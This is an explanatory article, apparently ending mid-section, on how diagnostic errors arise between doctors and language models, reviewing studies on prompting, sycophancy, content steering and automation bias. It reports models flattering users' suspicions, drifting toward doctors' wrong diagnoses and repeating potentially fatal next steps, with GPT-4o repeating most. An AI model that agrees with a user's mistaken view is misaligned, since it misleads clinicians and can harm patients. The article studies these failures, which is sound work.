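# How errors arise between doctors and language models in diagnosis

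## How a doctor consults a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by calculating what is likely to follow the text it already has. Doctors type questions about their patients into products that run on these models, such as ChatGPT. Some ask what could explain a patient's findings or which test should come next. Researchers have mostly measured how well a model answers questions they wrote themselves, but a working doctor's question may leave out the finding that mattered. It may also mention what the doctor already suspects, and the answer may lean that way. The doctor then has to decide whether to believe the answer. Errors can enter at any of these points, even when the model would have produced the right diagnosis if given a good question. In some experiments, a model alone has outscored doctors who could use it.

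### The tools, and how many doctors use them

Doctors consult a model through a tool, meaning the product with the text box. They use three kinds. One is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, which anyone can use for any purpose.

Medical question-answering services are for health professionals and draw on medical literature. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two: OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States, and ClinicalKey AI, which Elsevier sells by subscription. Such a service searches a chosen library of journals and guidelines, and a language model writes the answer from the search results and what it learned in training. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes answers easier to keep up to date, but it is less clear whether it improves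 diagnosis. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no substantial difference between ChatGPT and two retrieval-based medical services in how often they suggested the correct diagnosis or a plausible one. Rare diseases have few relevant papers, and a search can miss them if the doctor's wording does not match.

An assistant built into the patient record takes notes and test results straight from the chart. This saves the doctor from typing them in, but it also gives the model the guesses that earlier colleagues wrote in the notes. Such assistants were still rare in Britain when the Royal College of Physicians surveyed its members in June 2025. Of the 317 members who said which clinical tasks AI supported where they worked, fewer than 23 reported a language model inside the record.

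Estimates of how many doctors use these tools for diagnosis depend heavily on who asked and how. The most direct figure for 2026 comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February. Of 1,342 American physicians, 17% said they used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" of AI for any task and includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The 17% is also self-reported and covers every kind of AI, including image-reading software.

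Other surveys asked broader questions and found higher numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* found that 41% of doctors used AI for diagnosis support or for checking drug interactions, two uses that the company, which sells clinical reference software, counted together. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) found that 63% of doctors in the company's professional network were using AI in their practice, for any purpose, around the turn of the year. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), Elsevier's international survey of doctors and nurses, found that 49% used AI for work. Among those users, 56% used general tools frequently or always, and 34% used clinical tools that often, up from 22% a year before.

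Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) found that 28% of 2,108 British general practitioners used AI. Of the users who listed their tasks, 28% used it to support clinical decisions, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Hospital doctors may use it more. In the Royal College of Physicians' 2025 survey, 69% of 305 respondents put clinical questions to ChatGPT or Copilot through personal access, and 15% used a medical tool for diagnosis. But 30% of the members who answered a separate question never used AI in their clinical work, so the 305 were probably keener on AI than most.

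Diagnosis is a common reason for doctors to use these tools. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of general practice trainees in Germany, the use trainees reported most was listing possible diagnoses in unclear cases. Bagla and colleagues surveyed staff who look after inpatients at one large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of 54 respondents, 36 used AI, most of them through OpenEvidence. Among these users, 31 used it to generate possible diagnoses and 26 to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected, though most did either less than a quarter of the time. The sample is small and comes from a single hospital, but the 26 are relevant here because a doctor who asks for confirmation has usually included the suspected diagnosis in the question.

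### One consultation, from suspicion to action

Suppose a 58-year-old comes to an emergency department with atypical chest pain, without the crushing pressure of a textbook heart attack. The heart tracing (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) shows slight changes that could be harmless or could mean that the heart muscle is short of blood. A junior doctor suspects a muscle strain, but the patient is having a heart attack that causes only slight ECG changes. A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, would reveal it. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a very similar hypothetical case, in which the model lists muscle pain and anxiety first and the doctor delays the troponin test.

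The consultation begins when *the doctor forms a suspicion*, before typing anything. Medical training teaches doctors to keep a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. For this patient, the list might be heart attack, blood clot in the lung, inflammation around the heart, acid reflux and muscle strain, in that order. Two biases can distort it. Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis or figure one has seen. For example, the junior doctor thought of muscle strain before the tracing arrived and keeps it at the top afterwards, as if the tracing had been normal. (In Moëll and Sand Aronsson's case, the anchor comes from the model's reply. A model can also stay close to the first diagnosis in its prompt.) Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or crediting evidence that supports what one already believes, as when the doctor checks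 whether pressing on the chest wall hurts but never asks about shortness of breath.

Next *the doctor writes a prompt*. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the doctor's own text, any records the doctor pastes in, and instructions from the tool's maker that the doctor cannot see. The model splits all this into small pieces and calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given all the pieces so far. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. This procedure does not separate facts from opinions. If the doctor writes "58-year-old, chest pain, probably muscular", the words "probably muscular" enter the same calculation as the age and tend to make the model more likely to discuss muscles. A finding that the doctor leaves out has no direct influence on the answer.

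The wording of a question affects a model's answer even when the medical content stays the same. When *Green Shielding* (2026) put questions into more neutral form, the models' lists of diagnoses became more selective and looked more like a clinician's. The hidden instructions given to a model also affect its answers. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that makers change these instructions without the user seeing it, and that one such update led to excessive agreement with users.

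Then *the model answers*, and its training can also make it tend to agree with the doctor. A model first learns from a large amount of text, and its makers then adjust it using human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the adjustment makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The raters want correct answers, but they can't check every claim, and an answer that matches what a rater already thinks tends to look correct. If raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, the adjustment unintentionally rewards agreement as if it were quality, because it uses only the raters' choices and not their reasons.

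This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The junior doctor adds "I think this is a strain, do you agree?" and the model agrees. Given the same findings without that sentence, it would have listed a heart attack first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) distinguish sycophancy from content steering, in which the doctor's own diagnoses or plans appear, beyond what the model would have produced alone, in an answer that reads as independent analysis. Content steering is harder to catch because it can occur without any explicit agreement in the answer.

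*The doctor then judges the answer*, using the text on the screen and what they already know, perhaps with only a minute to do it. Automation bias is accepting automated advice without making the checks that would have exposed its error. For example, a doctor might read in the reply that slight changes on the tracing are common at the patient's age. An older tracing in the patient's file would show that the changes are new, but the doctor does not open it.

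Finally, *the doctor acts*, by ordering the troponin test or sending the patient home with painkillers. Over-reliance is following wrong advice. Unlike automation bias, the term describes the outcome, not how the doctor reached it, since a doctor can check carefully and still be fooled. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two laboratory experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her co-authors. Doctors treated imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, and in the first experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups. The doctors still judged it more effective in the patients labelled "highly sensitive", and they made the same mistake in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect on anyone. The AI was a classifier, not a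 language model, and the disease was fictitious, so the doctors had no experience of it to weigh against the label.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. For example, a language model lists a heart attack first among the possible diagnoses and recommends a troponin test, but the junior doctor dismisses this as the model's usual caution and sends the patient home without the test.

### How researchers test it, and what the tests leave out

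Researchers can rarely watch these steps in a clinic, where nobody may know the true diagnosis for days. Most work instead with vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients and have an established diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues took 61 from the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series of published case histories. They gave each model the vignette alone and recorded its differential diagnosis and recommended next steps. Then they gave it the same vignette with an expert's reasoning attached, including a list that contained the right diagnosis. In a further condition, they attached deliberately bad reasoning, which left the right diagnosis off the list and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose. Whenever they attached reasoning, the researchers still told the model to do its own analysis. Because only the attached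 reasoning changes, a consistent difference between the answers must come from that reasoning. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team ran repeated simulations, 20 per model in the analysis of harmful advice.

Some experimenters plant an error in the prompt. Others plant it in the model's reply and observe what human doctors do with it. These designs test different halves of the consultation, so a result from one provides little evidence about the other half. In the main simulations by Lopez and colleagues, no human doctor judged or acted on a reply.

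A planted opinion must also contain no new medical facts, because otherwise a change of answer may be reasonable. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests models with simulated patients instead of doctors, has the patient state a belief without adding clinical information, so any shift towards that belief counts as sycophancy.

Researchers must also choose how to score the answers. The simplest score is whether the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, and a stricter one is whether it comes first. Lopez and colleagues used both, and had clinicians grade each bad next step by the harm it could do, from mild to death. For longer answers, researchers write a rubric, a marking scheme that might award points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings for and against it, and for sensible further tests. When there are thousands of answers, a second model often marks them. *Green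 Shielding* used one to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing. It also used models to draw up the reference lists, with a preliminary check by experts. A score can mislead, because a model that merely repeats the expert's list scores well when the list contains the right answer. Lopez and colleagues concede that they could not easily separate such copying from better reasoning.

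The most common complaint about vignettes is that they are too tidy. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, describes a study that partly addressed this. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford took 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department, using the records as they stood at arrival, at first contact with a physician and at admission. They compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 series with those of doctors, and two physicians graded the opinions without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or beat the doctors at every stage, and its lead was largest at arrival, when the least information was available. So strong diagnostic scores are not just a product of tidy cases. But Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the tasks tested were only part of diagnosis. He said models are good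 at integrating information that a physician has selected from other sources, and at collecting information from a patient in words, but poor at the rest, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice and calling other people to find out more. The study also covered only internal medicine and emergency care, and newer models had outperformed the one it tested by the time Narang wrote.

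A vignette can miss errors that arise between doctor and model because its writer has already decided which findings are worth including. The invented case mentions the slight changes on the tracing, which a hurried junior doctor might fail to notice or write down. Doctors in an experiment also know that no patient will be harmed, and they usually have no other patients waiting.

The rate at which doctors accept planted errors is also not the rate of harm in practice, which depends on how often the tool is wrong. The share of consultations in which a doctor accepts a wrong answer is the share in which the tool is wrong, multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that doctors accept. Experiments with planted errors measure the acceptance rate but set the error rate by design. If doctors accept 40% of wrong answers, they will accept one in 2% of consultations when the tool is wrong 5% of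 the time, and in 8% when it is wrong 20% of the time. The two rates may not be independent, since a doctor who has seen a tool be right for months has less reason to check it than a volunteer who suspects that errors have been planted.

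## Vague and incomplete prompts

Much of the interest in how doctors word their questions stems from an awkward result from late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American physicians, 24 of them still in specialist training, an hour each to work through up to six vignettes. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, through ChatGPT. Everyone could use ordinary references such as UpToDate and Google.

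The doctors filled in a form for each case, and graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 used a rubric to score both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval -4 to 8), so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a slight harm.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same cases with no doctor involved, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. It scored 92%, while the doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76%. The 92% comes from only three runs through six cases. The model's lead over the doctors without GPT-4 is fairly secure, but it could plausibly have been anything from 2 to 30 points.

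### Why the doctors scored below the model

Goh and colleagues suspected that differences in prompting explained the gap. Their own prompt contained the whole vignette and careful instructions, while the doctors had no training and typed whatever they liked. If the amount of information explains the gap, doctors who pasted in the whole vignette should have outscored those who typed a line. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, tested this with chat logs from the same trial and a companion trial on treatment decisions. They sorted 253 completed cases by how much of the vignette the doctor had entered: all of it, selected sections, a summary in the doctor's own words, or a short query like a web search. The first and last approaches were the most common, but no approach was associated with higher scores.

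This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the prompting explanation, because the doctors chose their own approach. A doctor who already knows the answer may type a short query to check one detail and score well, while one who is struggling may paste in the whole case. These choices could hide a real benefit of fuller prompts, and Siden and colleagues warn that the risk of such confounding is high. They also could not reliably classify what the doctors had told the model to do with the text, so better instructions might still have helped.

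In the preprint *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, Healy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 doctors in the UK. Each doctor answered structured questions on four vignettes, two with a model and two without. This time doctors scored higher with the model (73.7%) than without it (66.3%), but still 21.3 points below the model alone. Judging by the logs, a likely reason is that the doctors put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model.

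In such tests, a doctor who asks the model only for a list of diagnoses must still work out the findings against each one, and loses points for any left out. A model working alone answers every question on the form. Part of the difference in scores therefore probably comes from how much of the form the model filled in, rather than how well the doctors wrote their prompts. This also fits Siden and colleagues' findings, since a doctor can paste in a whole vignette and still ask only one question about it.

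Another possibility is that the doctors read the right answer and rejected it. Epocrates cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. That pattern could arise because people override a stronger adviser or because they never ask it the right question. Siden and colleagues did not check whether the model's replies in the American logs were accurate, so it is unknown how often a doctor in that trial saw the correct diagnosis and left it out.

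The vignettes may also have suited the model, since doctors had already selected and summarized the facts. The model had probably not memorized the answers, because the cases had never been public. The researchers had also used plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash", in place of some terms that could give away the diagnosis. Tidy cases help to explain the model's 92% score, but not why doctors with the same text did so much worse, even though some of them pasted all of it into the model.

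The evidence best supports the explanation from the British logs, that doctors used the model for too little of the task. But the gap depends on the task and the tool. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* contrasts Goh and colleagues' result with a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five vignettes about treatment. In that trial, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, and the doctors who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

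### What a missing finding does

In a clinic, the doctor has to write the case vignette, and omitting a fact from the prompt can change the order of the differential diagnosis. Suppose the junior doctor in the earlier chest pain example types one line: "58-year-old, chest pain since this morning, chest wall tender. What could it be?"

Suppose that of 100 patients who fit that description, 60 have a strained muscle, 5 are having a heart attack, and the rest have something else. A strain is 12 times as likely as a heart attack, so a reasonable reply might list it first and mention a heart attack further down as something to rule out. The doctor has probably read that warning many times and may not act on it.

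A full prompt would add that the patient gets breathless on the stairs, that the ECG shows slight changes, that last year's ECG did not show them, and that nobody has measured troponin yet. The table tracks the two facts about the ECG, and all its numbers are invented.

| What the prompt contains | Patients with a strain | Patients with a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| The one-line description | 60 | 5 |
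| The same, plus slight ECG changes | 20 | 4 |
| The same, plus no such changes last year | 3 | 3 |

If the doctor reports only slight changes on the tracing, a strain is still five times as likely as a heart attack, because many people of that age have harmless changes. Once the doctor adds that the changes are new, the two diagnoses are equally likely. A heart attack is far more dangerous to miss, so it should now come first on the list, and the troponin test becomes urgent. The comparison with last year's tracing changes the list more than any other detail, and the doctor has to open the old file to make it. A model's answer can shift in the same direction when the prompt includes the comparison, although the model does not work through a table like this one.

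*Green Shielding* tested how leaving information out of a prompt affects GPT-4.1-mini's diagnostic accuracy. The model answered 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, without seeing the multiple-choice options. Its accuracy fell from 59.9% on the full questions to 51.3% when test results and vital signs (such as pulse and blood pressure) were removed, and to 38.0% when the history of the symptoms was removed instead. Removing the history changed about 25 answers in every 100 from right to wrong, and about 3 from wrong to right.

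On a harder set of 921 questions, removing either kind of information lowered the model's score by about 3 points, but the score started at only 19.3% and could not fall much further. The larger drop on MedQA suggests that a doctor who pastes in the blood results and skips the patient's story may be leaving out the more useful information. The exact figures will not apply in a clinic because GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, exam writers include most details for a reason, and the researchers removed a whole category of information at a time. A hurried doctor is more likely to leave out one or two items.

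Members of the public leave out a lot when they describe their own symptoms. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* describes an Oxford study in which participants who used a language model identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, against 47% for a control group who did their own research. In one case, the model Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant had not said where the pain was. A doctor would be much less likely to forget that, so these figures are a poor guide to how well doctors would do with a model.

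Doctors also leave things out because they try to include only what is relevant. Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians who had just worked through three cases with GPT-4, and several had shortened the case on purpose. One wanted to keep the model from "going down rabbit holes". Another thought the full text would "overwhelm" it. A third had listed the "pertinent positives", the findings that are present and seem to matter.

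Which details seem relevant to a doctor depends on the diagnosis they have in mind. A doctor who suspects a muscle strain may mention the box the patient lifted yesterday but omit last year's ECG. The resulting summary can be accurate and name no suspected diagnosis, yet still make a strain seem much more likely than the full case would. The model then answers without the contrary evidence, and the doctor may take its reply as a second opinion on the whole case.

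One physician who tried both pasting the case and summarizing it felt that the model had picked up on parts of the pasted case that their own summary had "glossed over". That is one person's impression, and in the trial logs the doctors who wrote summaries did not score measurably worse than the others. But every doctor in the trial still had the full vignette on the screen, while a doctor who summarizes a real patient may have no complete version to go back to.

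### Wording and narrow questions

The wording of a prompt can change the answer even when the prompt includes every finding. *Green Shielding* added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to each MedQA question, and 13.6% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When the researchers instead rewrote the questions in the patient's voice, 15.2% switched. Average accuracy barely changed in either test, because about as many answers improved as got worse. Some of the switches were probably due to chance. Still, a doctor asking about one patient could get a right or wrong answer depending on the phrasing.

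The form of the question had a larger effect. The same model scored 82.1% with the multiple-choice options and 59.9% without them. The options make the question easier because the right answer is on the list and the model only has to pick it out. A doctor with a puzzling patient has no such list, so a high score on a multiple-choice exam is weaker evidence of how much the model will help.

Tidier wording can make a model's answer less safe. The same researchers took 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and had a model rewrite each one as a short, neutral case description followed by a single diagnostic question. Across five models, the rewritten questions produced shorter lists of possible diagnoses. A larger share of those diagnoses was plausible, but the lists left out more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones. Fewer answers also expressed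 uncertainty.

A doctor's usual summary looks a lot like those rewritten questions, so doctors may be getting short, confident lists that omit the condition they most need to rule out. This is an inference from patients' messages, and the model-written reference lists were imperfect. When two clinicians checked 50 of them, both found a dangerous condition missing in 10. Still, a doctor can easily guard against the problem by asking for the conditions that would be most dangerous to miss as well as the most likely ones.

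A question can also be too narrow. Suppose the junior doctor asks, "How do I treat a chest wall strain in a 58-year-old?" The model may give correct advice about painkillers and rest. But the question assumes the diagnosis and doesn't ask for alternatives, so the model would have to go beyond it to raise the possibility of a heart attack. The doctor could make the diagnosis part of the task by asking, "What could explain these findings?"

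Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, seven of whom had used short queries on at least one case, often when they had largely settled on an answer and needed only a few details. One did so deliberately, to avoid getting the diagnosis from a computer first. This is a reasonable way for doctors to protect their own judgment, and a short query works well when the doctor is right. Because the doctors who searched this way often already had an answer, their scores provide little evidence about cases in which that answer was wrong.

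### Models that answer when they should ask

Missing information would matter less if the model asked for it. A senior colleague who heard only the one-line description would probably ask what the ECG showed, but models tend to answer anyway. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, attributed this to training that teaches models to answer any question, even an incomplete one. They built a simulation in which one program plays a patient who may reveal only part of the story at first. A second program plays the expert and, when its confidence is low, asks more questions before giving a diagnosis.

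Newer models still tend to settle early on one diagnosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of 21 models on 29 vignettes, led by Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, as Medical Economics reported, but they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. A model that goes straight to one answer may do well once all the results are in, but the doctor needs the list of possible diagnoses more at the start of a consultation, because it determines which questions to ask and which tests to order.

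One attempt to change this is BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive), described in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan and colleagues, 2026). It makes the model break down what it is unsure about and then follow rules for how to respond. According to the project's own page, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the rules depend on how complex the case is and how confident the model is. The model answers if the case is routine and its confidence is high, asks for clarification if it is uncertain, and refers the case to a human expert if it is uncertain and the stakes are high. The version tested uses prompting, without retraining the model.

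Researchers tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a difficult health benchmark, and ran each model five times. With BODHI, the share of replies that included an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

The quality of the replies improved much less evenly. GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose by 16.6 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by only 2.2, even though it went from never asking questions to asking them most of the time. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the framework had been tested only on vignettes. The results therefore do not show whether a busy doctor would look up the answers, or whether the diagnosis would improve if they did. For the patient with chest pain, a general question about other symptoms would probably bring out the breathlessness, but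 only a question about earlier tracings would reveal that the ECG changes are new.

There is also some evidence that instructions cannot fully solve the problem. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of how noise and ambiguity make models less reliable on medical questions, varied the instructions and found the same broad trends. It concluded that the models' lack of humility is an inherent bias that better prompts cannot easily remove. This may not contradict the BODHI result, because *CLEAR* tested which answer a model picked when the alternatives were wrong, while Arslan and colleagues looked at whether an open-ended reply contained a question. An instruction can easily add a question to a reply and still leave the model too ready to commit to an answer when it has to choose.

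A tool can also prompt the doctor while the patient is still there. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a model. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the tool took about 11% longer.

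This design is closer to practice than a vignette because the doctor has to draw out the facts. But the tool displayed diagnoses as well as suggested questions, so the result cannot show that the questions made the difference. The doctors without the tool could not use any reference material, which favored the tool. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

### Training doctors to write better prompts

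Goh and colleagues proposed training as a remedy, and their results faintly support it. Among doctors who already used language models more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than those without it. Among less experienced users there was no difference. But the groups were small, and the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −7 to 16). The more experienced users had also practised with chatbots, which is not the same as being taught to use them.

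Cusacovich and colleagues think more recent evidence suggests that the benefit may depend on structured training in AI literacy (how these systems work and where they fail) or on a better way of working with the model. The largest gain comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan, described by Managed Healthcare Executive. Fifty-eight physicians reviewed six vignettes, and those with a model scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those without. Less experienced doctors gained the most. The model alone did better than the assisted doctors overall, but the assisted doctors did better in about a third of cases.

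The difference of almost 29 points cannot all be credited to training, because the trial randomly assigned doctors to have a model or not, and did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. The doctors without a model also scored far lower than their American counterparts in Goh and colleagues' trial, which left more room for improvement. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give every doctor the same model and teach only a randomly chosen half how to use it.

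It is also uncertain what such a course should teach. The usual advice is to give the model a role, supply context and specify the form of the answer, but the trial logs could not show whether doctors who did this scored higher. Siden and colleagues recommend finding out under controlled conditions which prompting styles work before testing them with doctors. The British logs suggest that a course could include a simpler lesson, which is to ask the model more of the case's questions.

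## How a suspected diagnosis in the prompt steers the model

When doctors give a model more detail about a case, they often include the diagnosis they suspect. This may help, because an experienced doctor's hunch carries information about the patient. It may also pull the model's answer towards a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor may then mistake the model's repetition of their own idea for a second opinion. Lopez and colleagues measured this pull by comparing models' answers with and without a doctor's reasoning in the prompt.

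### Measuring content steering

Content steering is measured as the number of the doctor's diagnoses that appear in the model's list when the prompt includes the doctor's reasoning, minus the number that appear when it does not. The subtraction is needed because a competent model and a competent doctor will name some of the same diagnoses anyway.

Suppose the junior doctor's list for the patient with chest pain contains muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage, acid reflux and anxiety. From the findings alone, the model lists heart attack, blood clot in the lung, inflammation around the heart, acid reflux and muscle strain, which includes two of the doctor's four diagnoses. When the prompt also contains the doctor's list, the model lists muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage, acid reflux, heart attack and anxiety. This includes all four of the doctor's diagnoses, but heart attack has dropped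 from first to fourth and the blood clot is no longer listed.

Nothing in that reply expresses agreement. *When Helpfulness Backfires* documents a more visible failure. In its tests, models did not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw. Anyone who rereads such an exchange can see the bad request and the model's compliance.

A list of diagnoses steered by the doctor's suspicion looks just like an independent one. To notice the difference, the doctor would need to see the list the model gives when the prompt leaves the suspicion out, and in an ordinary consultation nobody has asked for that list.

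Lopez and colleagues began with 78 Case Records from 2024 to early 2026 and dropped 17, mainly because the opening description contained too little information to reach the diagnosis. For each of the other 61, they removed the published discussion from the vignette and turned that discussion into an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mostly in how much reasoning (working text generated before the answer) the model could do. They ran every case 20 times in each configuration and instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

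The models' answers still moved closer to the expert's. The models named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when given only the case, and in 93.5% when the expert's reasoning was included. For next steps, such as tests and specialist consultations, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Runs that named none of the expert's diagnoses fell from 2.8% to 0.1%.

The effect was much larger in some models than in others. The share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in the model's list rose by about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting, and by about 49 points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3. For next steps, GPT-4o had the largest increase, at 53 points. Some models may therefore still have copied the doctor substantially, despite the instruction not to. Overlap also rose when the researchers gave GPT-4o lists that practising doctors had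 written in an earlier Stanford-led trial, so the effect does not depend on polished expert reasoning.

### Gains and losses in accuracy

Moving towards an expert's view often helps the model. When the prompt included the expert's reasoning, the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the model's list more often. This held in all 21 configurations, with an average gain of 20.4 points. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning to 44.2 for Qwen3 without reasoning.

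Part of this gain comes from repeating the expert's list, which always contained the right diagnosis. Suppose a model finds the right diagnosis by itself in 75 of 100 cases. A program with no medical knowledge would raise the score to 100 by adding the expert's list to the model's. The list could also raise the score by helping the model the way multiple-choice options help on an exam, or by leading it to work through the findings better.

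With expert reasoning in the prompt, all 21 configurations also put the right diagnosis first more often. The models probably made some use of the case, because copying the expert's list would not show them which diagnosis belongs at the top unless the expert's order revealed it. This could help a doctor who has listed the right diagnosis but has not settled on it. But the right diagnosis was already on that doctor's list, so the average gain overstates what the model contributed.

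To create deliberately bad reasoning, the researchers deleted the right answer from the expert's list and added poor next steps. When the prompt included this reasoning, the models listed the right diagnosis less often than when they worked alone, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points and LLaMA 3.3's by 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

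The doctor's list left out the right diagnosis but didn't argue against it. The prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, so the doctor's suggestions may plausibly have taken places that the right one would otherwise have had. The poor next steps may also have contributed, because they pointed away from the right diagnosis. The experiment changed the list and the next steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

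The 20.4-point gain arises when the doctor has already thought of the right diagnosis, and the 5.4-point loss arises when the doctor has not and most needs the model to supply it. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that sharing one's reasoning helps on balance. Missing the right diagnosis is not rare in difficult cases. In 25 of the 92 answers that Lopez and colleagues took from the Stanford-led trial, the doctor neither listed the right diagnosis nor proposed the next steps needed to reach it.

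The true losses could be larger than the measured ones, because some of the models may have seen the published cases in training, which would make them more likely to keep the right answer. But the losses could also be smaller. The doctor's list was an expert's list with one item missing, and a struggling doctor's list might contain weaker alternatives that a model might reject more easily.

More reasoning helped some models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it worked alone and in 65.1% after the flawed input, a loss of 10.4 points. At its higher reasoning settings, it lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points, while its reasoning version lost 3.9. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points with no clear pattern across its settings, so more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the loss. Doctors also may not know which setting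 a tool's maker has chosen.

### Harmful next steps

The researchers used the poor next steps as a second outcome. Each case had three to six of them. Some delayed the diagnosis or a necessary treatment, and others exposed the patient to needless procedures. For the patient with chest pain, an equivalent would be to send him home and repeat the heart tracing in a week. Clinicians graded the steps for harm on a World Health Organization scale and set aside 13 as harmless, which left 246.

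The table shows the share of these steps that appeared in the models' own recommendations. For individual models, a step counts if it appeared in at least one of the 20 runs.

| Potential harm | All 21 configurations, at least one run | All 21 configurations, more than half the runs | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
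| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated fewer of the more dangerous steps, which suggests that they filter out some bad advice. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the share of steps repeated fell with each increase in severity. GPT-4o hardly filtered at all. It repeated more than three-quarters of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and 29.6% of them in more than half of its runs.

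The difference between the first two columns of figures matters to a doctor who asks only once. The first column counts a step in full even if it appears in just one run out of 20, but a single consultation would probably not produce that step. For the average model, the chance of a potentially fatal echo in any one reply was therefore well below 32%. The published percentages also imply that the most severe group contained only 27 steps, so one step more or less changes a model's figure for that group by almost 4 points.

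The table counts all harmful steps that appeared after the doctor's flawed input, including those the model would have recommended without it. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a percentage point when the researchers attached them, so it may have recommended many of the steps in its column anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, an increase that only the doctor's input can explain.

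Lopez and colleagues also tried several remedies, including telling the model that the doctor was unsure, and studied what happens when a doctor argues with the model's first answer. Since no doctor read the replies, it is unknown how many harmful steps a doctor would have carried out. The doctor who proposed a step is perhaps the person least likely to object when the model recommends it.

### One vivid detail

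A doctor can also steer a model by mentioning a detail that suggests a diagnosis without naming it. Nadkarni and Omar tested such details on both clinicians and models in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai in New York.

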